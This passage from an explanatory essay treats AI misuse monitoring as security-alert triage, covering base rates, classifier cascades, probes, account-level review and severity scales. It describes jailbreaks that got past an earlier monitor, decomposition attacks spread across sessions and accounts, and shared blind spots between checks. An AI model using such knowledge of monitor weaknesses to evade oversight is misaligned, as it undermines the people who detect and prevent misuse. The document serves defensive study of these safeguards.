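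A published test result had a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document published with the model to describe its safety tests, reports that the model scored 0.868 on a test about hate, where its predecessor had scored 0.943. OpenAI investigated and found that requests to translate text containing disallowed content had caused the lower score. The text was offensive, but OpenAI's rules allow the model to translate it.

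Benign triggers are harder to clear when the innocent explanation is outside the conversation. For example, a security tester hired to try to break into a client's server might ask a model for code that exploits a flaw in it. The request is legitimate, but a criminal could send the same words. The center in Illinois could recognize its testers by their network addresses because it knew which firms it was working with. An AI company is not a party to the tester's contract with the client. It could ask to see the contract, but a criminal could forge one.

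OpenAI deals with this partly by vetting people in advance and reserving the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for trusted defenders, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). This resembles a SOC's list of approved scanners and has the same weakness, since an attacker who steals an approved tester's account also gets the tester's privileges. Everyone else faces stricter safeguards. OpenAI estimated that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that release, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledged that they can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

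The SOC in Illinois counted an attack as successful if it damaged or compromised the center's systems or leaked its data, all of which its analysts could investigate. Suppose a fraudster asks a language model for friendly messages to people who have shown interest in an investment, the model writes them, and some recipients send money to a company that doesn't exist. The AI company has the messages but not the bank transfers. If it waited for proof of a loss, it would confirm very few cases, so it makes more sense to count the misuse as successful once the model has given useful help to a fraud.

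Such cases may also be among the least likely to raise an alert. The request for friendly messages looks like ordinary sales work, much as the attackers who logged in with valid accounts looked like ordinary researchers. A team that judges its classifiers by the cases they flagged would not know how many of these it had missed.

### Refused requests

A refused request for instructions for making a weapon is most like an attempted attack in a SOC. SOCs mostly treat attempts as noise, with good reason. In the data from Illinois, about 75% of the attacking addresses were active on only one day. Among those with enough connections to analyze, about two-thirds behaved like bots. Bots scan huge numbers of machines, so a scan is weak evidence that anyone is interested in a particular target, and the SOC can block the address without investigating further.

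A refused request usually provides more evidence about a person, because somebody with an account chose the words and sent them to the model. The refusal may not stop that person. The users behind the Central African and Takaichi campaigns both continued after the model refused a request.

Even in a SOC, an attempt can be an early warning. Yang and colleagues found that the database attacker had scanned the center on five different days about a month before the break-in, including the server the attacker later compromised. Each scan raised an alert, but thousands of similar alerts arrived every day, so nobody had a reason to pick out those five.

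Many harmless people ask for things that a model refuses. Some are writing thrillers or studying chemistry, and others only want to see what the chatbot will do. Models also refuse by mistake, at a rate that changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. The number of refusals could therefore fall after an upgrade even if users behaved exactly as before.

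A user whose request the model refuses can still be very unlikely to be planning an attack. In a hypothetical population of a million users, 10 are planning an attack. The model refuses a request from 8 of them and from 10,000 of the other users. A refused user is then about 80 times as likely to be planning an attack as a user picked at random, but the chance is still only 8 in 10,008, or less than 0.1%.

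So a refused request should count as weak evidence of intent. It can't justify a ban, let alone a call to the police, but it seems reasonable to keep it on the account's record for a limited time, so that it adds weight if the user rewords the request or asks for its parts separately. OpenAI has some of the tools for this. One safeguard combines safety signals from a user's different conversations, and OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

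If flagging a user leads to more refusals, a monitoring team could count those refusals as further evidence of misuse, and a wrong flag would then appear to be confirmed. The team should therefore ignore, or at least discount, refusals that an unflagged user wouldn't have received.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

A refused user is very unlikely to be planning an attack because so few users plan attacks. Every detector of rare events has the same problem, and Bayes' rule gives its size.

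Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* conversations, *N* × *b* are misuse, and the detector flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) conversations are harmless, and the detector flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Precision is the number of real cases flagged divided by the total number flagged. *N* appears in every term and cancels out, which leaves:

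precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When the base rate of misuse, *b*, is low, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so precision depends on how *b* times the recall, *r*, compares with the false positive rate, *f*. Recall can't be higher than 1, so if the false positive rate is much larger than the base rate, most alerts are false however good the detector is at recognizing misuse.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they interpret a test for it. Axelsson imagined a system that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 20 in a million. Suppose a detector catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones.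 Its precision is 66%, so a third of its alerts are false. If it catches only 70% of the intrusion records, precision falls to about 58%. If it catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, precision drops to about 2%.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. In the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) uses the same calculation and assumes that a single security officer needs fewer than half of the alarms to be false. Axelsson thought even half was generous, because most people would have stopped trusting the alarm by that point.

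### A million conversations a day

Suppose an AI company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, 10 of which involve serious misuse. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but a classifier with these rates would sound impressive.

On an average day, the classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 real cases. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations, or 0.5%. Reviewers therefore receive about 5,009 alerts, of which roughly 1 in 527 is real. A second check could sort these alerts before anyone reads them.

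The next table shows what happens when the company changes the classifier, or looks for something more common:

| Cases per million conversations | Recall | False positive rate | Alerts a day | Real cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5% | 5,009 | 9.5 | 0.19% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.5% | 5,010 | 10 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.05% | 505 | 5 | 0.99% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.001% | 19.5 | 9.5 | 49% |
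| 1,000 | 95% | 0.5% | 5,945 | 950 | 16% |

Perfect recall barely changes precision. The third row shows what might happen if the company raised the score needed for an alert. It would have a tenth as many alerts to read, but the classifier would miss five serious cases a day, and 99% of the alerts would still be false. To make about half the alerts real without losing recall, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to around 1 in 100,000. The last row shows why the same classifier can be quite useful against a common problem, such as spam, and nearly useless on its own against a rare one.

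Accuracy, the share of all conversations labeled correctly, is a poor measure of a classifier here. The classifier in the first row is about 99.5% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate while missing every case of misuse.

The example treats conversations as unrelated, but real alerts cluster. The security tester may set off the same classifier every working day, so 5,000 false alerts could come from far fewer people, and clearing those people once would remove many of the alerts. Offenders also have more than one conversation, so the company has more than one chance to catch them. But a recall of 95% on test data may not hold against people trying to avoid detection.

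The false positive rate is also hard to measure when it has to be this small. A test on 10,000 harmless conversations will most likely produce no false alarms if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, or even if it is twice that. The company therefore can't use the test to learn whether half or a third of its alerts would be real.

### How often models break the rules

No company has a reliable count of serious misuse to put into this formula. The closest published numbers are estimates of how often a model's answers break the company's own content rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) estimated that about 47 in every 100,000 of the model's outputs would violate its harassment policy. The estimate was about 56 in every 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.5 in April, and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

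OpenAI makes these estimates before it releases a model. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. Software then grades the new answers against OpenAI's policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used only text conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

The fall from 56 to 8.6 probably isn't a great improvement, because OpenAI had changed its method too much to compare the results with those in the earlier card. With the new method, it predicted about the same number of violations overall for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The clearest changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and a fall in disallowed mental health responses, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

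None of these figures is a base rate of serious misuse, mainly because they measure the model's answers rather than the user's purpose. A request for weapon instructions that the model refuses counts as a success for the model, even if the user is dangerous. A polite message that helps a scam may break no content rule when read alone. The figures can also overstate serious misuse, because harassment and sexual content include a lot of material that no monitoring team would treat as an emergency. The estimates also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, which would stop some of the violating answers from reaching anyone.

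OpenAI's test results on deliberately difficult prompts are even less suitable. Several models fail on a few percent of these prompts, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The grading software also has a base-rate problem. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harassment, it would report 10 violations per 100,000 turns even if there were none, which is more than the whole estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior, and uses the estimates mainly to compare models, where some of the grader's mistakes should cancel out.

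Random samples also have to be very large to find anything this rare. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a related test on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case only if the true rate is about 0.003% or higher. In the worked example, where the base rate is 0.001%, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one serious case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

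## Triage: from a flagged message to an investigated account

Software does the detection before an alert reaches a person. In triage, an analyst or a second piece of software briefly reviews the alert and either resolves it or passes it on for investigation, a slower attempt to establish what happened. Triage removes most alerts from the queue, while prioritization only sets the order in which people look at them. Triage mistakes are easy to overlook because nobody may ever look at a dismissed alert again.

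### What a first-tier analyst does with an alert

Junior analysts rely heavily on habit and on what colleagues have told them, so two people in the same SOC may handle the same alert quite differently. In 2023, Kersten and colleagues tested whether a fixed structure would help. A tier 2 analyst worked through ten alerts, noted all the information that mattered and arranged it into a procedure. Two more senior experts tried the procedure on other alerts and criticized it until all three agreed. The final procedure has 13 steps in four stages. The last column of the table adapts these steps to misuse monitoring, which the researchers did not study.

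| Stage | What the SOC analyst checks | What a reviewer at an AI company could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How specific and how old the detection rule is, and whether the SOC has agreed to monitor that part of the network | What is this classifier meant to detect, and how easily does ordinary use set it off? |
| Additional alerts | How often the same alert has appeared before, and what else the same machines have set off | Has this account set off other classifiers? |
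| Context | Logs, the amount of traffic, what the machine is for, and whether its behavior changed | What came before and after the flagged message, and what does this person normally use the model for? |
| Attack evidence | What the attack is, where it came from and whether it worked | Did the model give useful help, and is there a real target or plan? |

Unlike a playbook, this procedure covers any alert about network traffic. It lists what to find out and leaves the decision to the analyst.

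The researchers took 178 alerts from the network of a customer of the SOC. Real attacks were too rare to study, so they replayed recorded malware attacks to produce another 22 alerts. Ten junior analysts each judged which of 80 alerts were worth escalating. Five had learned the procedure, and the other five had only the SOC's usual training. A tier 2 analyst supplied the correct answers for 50 alerts, including all 22 from the attacks.

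The analysts with the procedure judged 92% of the alerts correctly, against 82% for the others. The whole difference came from alerts that deserved escalation, where the first group was right 39 times out of 44 and the second 29 times. On alerts that deserved dismissal, both groups were right 53 times out of 56.

The analysts' notes help explain this. Analysts without the procedure typically dismissed an alert after a single check. One dismissed an alert about botnet traffic because the connection contained only 10 packets of data, fewer than the 50 in a rule of thumb about password guessing, which had nothing to do with this alert. Two others dismissed an alert because they expected it to be false, as alerts of that kind usually are. Analysts using the procedure expected the same, but they looked for related alerts, found one that involved the same address, and escalated.

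The experiment was small, and the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random. The first five recruits learned the procedure and the next five didn't, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two of the analysts who hadn't learned it got 18 out of 20 right, as did three of the five who had, so the procedure may help mostly by preventing bad performances. It also seemed to create work for tier 2, because analysts using it escalated 67 alerts out of 400, compared with 47 for those without it.

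In a 2025 follow-up by Kersten and colleagues, five junior analysts thought aloud through 400 investigations. They looked at context, such as logs, 97% of the time, but considered related or earlier alerts only 48% of the time. The researchers then built a panel into the SOC's software with a tab for each of the four stages. It fills in some information automatically and has ready-made searches for the rest. About a year later, four new analysts used it in 36 investigations and considered related alerts 89% of the time. On alerts from attacks, they needed a median of 5.5 actions, compared with 8 for the earlier group.

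The panel didn't reduce the number of actions analysts took on harmless alerts. One analyst had already found that an alleged data theft involved no successful connection, but kept checking whether the outside address was malicious. The researchers suggest that software should handle trivial alerts and people should use the panel for difficult ones. This seems sensible, though they only counted actions and didn't test whether the analysts' decisions improved.

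### Cheap checks before expensive ones

AI companies handle the trivial cases with a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes suspicious material to one that uses more. If the second check uses 100 times as much compute per message as the first and runs on 1% of the traffic, the two together use only twice as much compute as the first alone, and about a fiftieth of what the second would use on all traffic. The first check needs high recall, because anything it misses never reaches the second. It can produce many false alerts as long as the second removes most of them.

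OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports recall and precision for both stages of a cascade against biological weapons. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. In a test meant to represent ordinary traffic, it found 96.0% of the biology-related material (recall), and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology (precision). A reasoning model then checks whether the text belongs in a dangerous category, which determines whether the user may see it. Its recall was 83.8% and its precision was 64.7%.

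The two tests measured different things, so multiplying their recalls, which gives 80%, doesn't show how much dangerous material the cascade catches. The first test measured detection of biology as a topic, and most people who ask about biology are harmless. OpenAI filled the second with difficult cases, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The second test's precision is also a poor guide to precision on live traffic, because dangerous requests are much rarer there than in the test.

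OpenAI later extended the cascade to cybersecurity and added a new kind of classifier. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which use the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. If the classifiers indicate that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs another check to determine whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ.

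The 2026 card reports recall for the whole cascade, again on deliberately difficult material:

| Material checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 87.7% | 71.6% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 81.6% |

The overall figure probably counts a case as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer. If so, checking the prompt as well as the answer helps in biology but adds almost nothing in cybersecurity. If the two checks made independent errors, together they would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual figure of 81.6% implies that when the system missed a dangerous answer, it had nearly always missed the prompt too.

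Neither card gives the cascade's false positive rate. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a similar measure from a test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 4.7% of the benign ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and 1%. These results include the models' own refusals, and the benign requests came from a biology test, so the cascade's false positive rate for ordinary conversations is probably much lower.

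Anthropic has published refusal rates for ordinary traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, in 2025, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The second, a cascade from early 2026, refused 0.05% of traffic. On a million requests, that would be about 3,800 additional refusals for the first version and 500 total refusals for the second. Both figures cover requests that the system blocked, which may not be the ones a reviewer sees.

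The newer Anthropic system is efficient partly because it uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations much as OpenAI's do. A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse and restricted access to vetted partners. Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models. Its researchers found that probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones, and that combining a probe with a language model gives good accuracy with little computation.

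### A second stage for the million conversations

The imaginary company with a million conversations a day had 5,009 daily alerts, of which 9.5 were real. Suppose it adds a second stage that keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 real alerts (0.90 × 9.5) and 100 false ones (0.02 × 5,000) a day.

Reviewing time is also easy to estimate. Kersten and colleagues, after consulting senior analysts, allowed ten minutes for each network alert. A reviewer who has to read a week of someone's conversations may need longer, but at ten minutes the figures are:

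| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 5,009 | 109 |
| Real cases among them | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 8% |
| Overall recall | 95% | 85.5% |
| Reviewing time a day | 835 hours | 18 hours |

The company could never have reviewed the first set of alerts, which would take more than a hundred people working eight-hour shifts. Three people could review the second set, but the company would miss about one more case a day, and roughly 12 in 13 alerts would still be false.

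This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so the second stage wrongly passes 2% of harmless conversations whether or not the first stage flagged them. That is optimistic, because the first stage has already removed the easy cases. The harmless conversations that remain come disproportionately from chemistry students, security testers and crime writers, and the second stage is likely to misclassify them too. If it passed 20% of them, reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts a day, with a precision below 1%, and would need 168 hours to review them. If both stages made exactly the same mistakes on harmless conversations, the second would remove no false alerts at all.

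Shared mistakes have the opposite effect on recall. Both stages must flag a real case for it to reach a reviewer, so the company loses the fewest cases when both stages miss the same ones. If the second stage would catch 90% of all real cases and the first stage catches all of those, overall recall is 90% instead of 85.5%.

A model's refusals and its monitor work differently, and either can stop a dangerous answer, so an attacker benefits if both fail on the same prompt. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers, partly to make such joint failures less likely.

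A company deciding how many reviewers to hire should therefore test the second stage on alerts that the first stage produced. Testing it on ordinary conversations would greatly overstate how well it removes false alerts.

### Combining weak alerts

A SOC also reduces its pile of alerts by correlating them, which means grouping those that share a user, machine, address or time period and judging them together. For example, an employee might receive an email with a slightly suspicious link, open an unusual website late at night and then send out more data than normal. Each event alone might deserve a low priority, but together they could be an attack.

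Roelofs, Barbaro and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Harmony in the Noise*, describe a system at a company with more than 50,000 employees, apparently the Dutch bank ING, where most of them worked. The system groups alerts from four security tools into one case per employee per day. A machine-learning model then classifies each case as a likely attack or not, using 32 features, such as how many of the tools raised an alert and how much data the employee sent out. The system shows analysts which features influenced the result.

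The researchers report that the model found all 592 attacks in a validation set, with only 2 false positives. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because the model had probably been trained on close variants of nearly every one of those attacks. The researchers had only 12 real examples of attack days, all from exercises by the company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test the defenses. They generated almost 3,000 artificial variations on those 12 before dividing the data between training and validation.

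A second test used only real alerts from August 2021, when the red team attacked one workstation over four days. The model missed the first two days, when the attackers were only exploring and set off three alerts and then two, but it flagged the third and fourth. One detected attack is far too few to estimate recall. The smaller workload is a clearer benefit. The four tools produced about 1,600 alerts a day that month, and the researchers say the combined system typically produces two or three.

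They also compared two ways of labeling the training data. The model produced 2 false positives when trained on the incident response team's final verdicts and 31 when trained on the SOC's decisions to escalate. Both numbers come from data with many artificial attacks, but the difference makes sense because analysts often escalate cases they are only unsure about. An AI company would make the same mistake if it trained a classifier to treat every escalated conversation as misuse.

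### Message, conversation, account or cluster

The way the bank divided its cases also made the workstation attack harder to recognize. The system evaluated each day separately, so the four-day attack became four cases, and the first two contained very little. An AI company similarly has to choose whether a case is a message, a conversation, an account or a cluster of linked accounts.

Judging single messages is fast, so a company can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. It is also the easiest method to evade, because nearly all of the context is missing. A conversation shows how a request developed, but a user can start a new one at any time. An account's history shows what the user has been doing for weeks. OpenAI's 2025 system card assumes that a person who wanted to build a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, so the company worries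 more about a user who keeps getting bad answers than about any single one.

Researchers call a split-up task like the break-in at the medical supplier a decomposition attack. OpenAI includes such attacks in its threat model for Astra and warns that users may spread the steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. One defense researchers have tested is a monitor that judges each new request together with the earlier ones. This can expose a plan that becomes recognizable when its parts are combined. It fails if some of the parts never reach the monitor, and a longer history also gives the monitor more innocent material that could look sinister in combination.

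A company can't investigate every account that has ever set off an alert. The first-stage classifier in the worked example wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. If these errors were independent, a harmless person who has 200 conversations a month would have about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once that month, and the team would end up investigating its heaviest users. It makes more sense to consider how many flags an account has relative to its level of use, how serious they are, and whether they fit together. Ten flags for the same hobby are weaker evidence of misuse than three flags that look like consecutive steps of one plan.

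Clusters of linked accounts help against people who open new accounts after a ban or divide their work between several. But if the team links accounts too readily, one person's misuse makes strangers look guilty. A shared payment card is fairly good evidence that two accounts belong together, while a university's network address may be shared by thousands of students. OpenAI lets business customers whose users all share one account attach a safety identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can trace a flag to one end user and avoid punishing everyone who uses the same app.

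It is probably best to review a little material at first and more as suspicion grows. Automated checks can block single messages, a reviewer can begin with the conversation, and the team can examine the whole account before making any important decision. OpenAI does something like this for cybersecurity, where its monitors consider more context for users it has already assessed as high risk. This approach also spares most customers from having a stranger read their history. However, a careful attacker whose messages never trigger the first check will escape closer review.

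### A novelist or a planner

A user might spend four evenings writing scenes in which a man called Victor attacks the law firm that fired him, and a violence classifier might flag eleven of the messages. A reviewer who reads them one at a time cannot tell whether the user intends real violence. OpenAI tests its models on conversations with a similar difficulty, in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention but the wider conversation can.

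Suppose the rest of the account contains nine earlier chapters. The user has cut two pages of dialogue, moved the firm because the plot needed a river, and asked whether readers will still sympathize with Victor. After the attack scene, the user writes the funeral. A reviewer could dismiss this case in a few minutes.

Now suppose the firm and its street are real, and the user complained in a separate conversation about being fired by that firm. The user keeps asking about the building's doors after the story has stopped, and wants to know whether a method would work rather than whether a reader would believe it. One question is about next Thursday. This account needs urgent investigation.

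Useful clues are ones a planner would often leave and a novelist rarely would, such as details that could never appear in the story, a connection to the user's own grievances, or preparations outside the writing. The violence itself doesn't distinguish the two users, because both wrote it. A wish for realism is weak evidence of planning, since novelists also do research.

Even a strong clue may leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who write violent scenes is planning an attack, and a certain clue appears in half of the planners' accounts but in only 1 in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 such writers, about ten innocent people and, on average, half a planner would have the clue, so an account with it would have roughly a 5% chance of belonging to a planner. That is plenty of reason to look closer, but a poor basis for treating someone as a criminal. Several clues together are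 much stronger evidence, provided they don't all have the same innocent explanation.

In some cases, reading more of the account doesn't help. A novelist may set a book in a former workplace and use its real name and floor plan. Someone planning an attack may write convincing fiction. Someone else may be writing about revenge to calm down, and may not know how serious the thought is. The account may also be a day old, or the user may have deleted everything else, leaving no history to examine.

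A first-tier reviewer shouldn't have to choose between innocent and guilty in these cases. The reviewer can pass the case on with a note of what the account contains, what is missing and which further sign would change the assessment. But missing information alone shouldn't be enough to escalate a case. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, one analyst escalated a harmless alert because one step of the procedure had produced no evidence, although almost all the other steps pointed to dismissal. A reviewer who reasoned this way would escalate nearly every new account with a violent story in it.

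## Severity tiers

A reviewer who escalates a violent story has to tell colleagues how much harm would follow if the suspicion were correct (severity), how likely the suspicion is to be correct (confidence), and how soon the harm could come (urgency).

Severity, urgency and strength of evidence can differ a lot within one case. Someone asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen may be years from succeeding, so the case is severe but not very urgent. A case in which a scam victim is about to transfer $2,000 is less severe but can't wait until tomorrow. If a team uses a single label such as "high priority" for all three, the next person to open the case can't tell whether it needs an expert, more evidence or just a quick answer.

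### How the US government grades cyber incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) grades attacks on federal agencies with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. An agency must report an incident within an hour of its SOC identifying it, and CISA sends back a rating within another hour, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. The rating depends on eight factors:

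- functional impact, or how badly the incident disrupts services
- information impact, or what data the victim lost
- recoverability, or how much time and outside help recovery will take
- the location of the activity, from the public edge of the network to the systems that keep a plant safe
- the observed activity, or what the attacker has done so far
- the type of attacker
- cross-sector dependency, or how much other industries rely on the victim
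- potential impact, or what would happen nationally if the victim lost all service

CISA judges the last three itself, because it doesn't expect the victim to know them.

Each possible answer has a score, and each factor has a weight. Cyber Policy Portal's *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* describes the result as a weighted mean between 0 and 100. With weights *w* and scores *s*, the formula is:

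severity score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*₈*s*₈) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*₈)

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets outsiders try the method, but it uses example weights that differ from the government's.

Averaging can hide one extreme score. With eight equally weighted factors, an incident that scored 100 for potential impact and 0 for everything else would get 12.5 overall. This would be a serious flaw in misuse monitoring, because a planned attack has usually not disrupted anything yet.

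CISA converts the score to a level. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* numbers the levels from 0 to 5, and the scoring system splits the lowest in two:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5, Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives |
| 4, Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
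| 3, High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| 2, Medium | May have an impact |
| 1, Low | Unlikely to have an impact |
| 0, Baseline (minor) | Highly unlikely to have an impact |
| 0, Baseline (negligible) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

At level 3, CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which it must then report to Congress within seven days.

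The levels mix severity with likelihood. From 0 to 3, they rise mainly with likelihood, from "highly unlikely" to "likely", and hardly with the size of the harm. The lowest rating covers both unconfirmed events and unimportant ones. That may be tolerable when the victim can examine its own servers and settle the question in a day or two. An AI company often can't, so a grave but unconfirmed suspicion could keep the lowest rating for a long time.

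Severity levels can help a team with a hundred cases a day decide which to open first, though some experts doubt that they help much. Timothy Edgar of Brown University, quoted by Risk and Resilience Hub, argued that every incident is unique and that people should spend little or no time worrying about whether one is a three or a five. His objection is reasonable for rare national crises, which get plenty of individual attention anyway, but less persuasive for a team with that many cases.

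### The current NIST guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance on incident response, SP 800-61. In revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced a 2012 handbook on how to handle incidents. They dropped most of that detail because it now changes too quickly for a fixed document. They also note that organizations used to recover from most incidents within a day or two, while recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version therefore treats incident response as part of everyday risk management, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

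Nelson and colleagues write that evaluating an incident's risk and setting its priority are perhaps the most critical decisions in the process. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They recommend that staff check that an incident really happened, then estimate its severity and urgency separately. After a closer look, staff should set its priority by its scope, likely impact, time pressure and the resources available. The factors they suggest considering include how important the affected system is, how far the attack has progressed and who is behind it.

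The guidance contains no severity scale, and each organization chooses its own factors. That makes it easier to adapt to misuse monitoring than CISA's scoring system, where most factors describe a victim's network. An AI company could follow nearly all of the guidance by replacing "affected system" with "likely victim".

### What AI companies have published

OpenAI has not published a severity scale to go with its structured criteria for violence cases, but its threshold for telling the police, an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, combines urgency, confidence and severity. It must also have some severity grade for business customers, since Private Safety Processing sends it the severity of each alert. Anthropic's September report sorts misuse into seven harm areas but does not rank them. Neither company appears to have a public scale that would let an outsider compare the severity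 of a fraud case with that of a biological one.

The scales that do exist are for cybersecurity. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
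| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, SOC analysis | Allow, apart from mistakes |

These categories mostly reflect how useful a type of request is to attackers compared with defenders. They don't measure how much harm a particular user could do.

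In July 2026 Anthropic also published an early draft of a shared standard for jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft followed a disagreement about severity. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. They told the US Commerce Department, which imposed export controls, and Anthropic took two models offline worldwide for 19 days. Anthropic's own tests found that much weaker models could do the same things.

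The draft does grade severity, on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
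- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. For any other jailbreak, the total score sets a minimum level. Graders can raise the level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

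Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US agencies decided which flaws to fix mainly by CVSS score, although the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected machine is. CISA has since switched to an approach that accounts for context. The newsletter predicts similar trouble with jailbreaks, since the same technique is far more dangerous on a model that can operate a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. It also questions whether AI companies should own a standard used to grade their own products.

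The jailbreak scale grades techniques, so a misuse-monitoring team can't use it to rank users. Someone might use a CJS-4 jailbreak out of curiosity and do nothing with the result. The romance scammers in Cambodia did a lot of damage with messages and translations that needed no hacking expertise.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has separately tried to score the people who misuse its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, the catalog SOCs use to find gaps in their detection. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to the catalog, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

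Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100 and a corresponding tier of low, medium, high or critical. The score is the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so one zero makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to keep track of cases like a beginner who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit or a malware author with no known victim. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

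Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, and accounted for about 8% of its variation. The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly weak predictor, at 0.27. The strongest marker of high risk was using the model for lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts did this, and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

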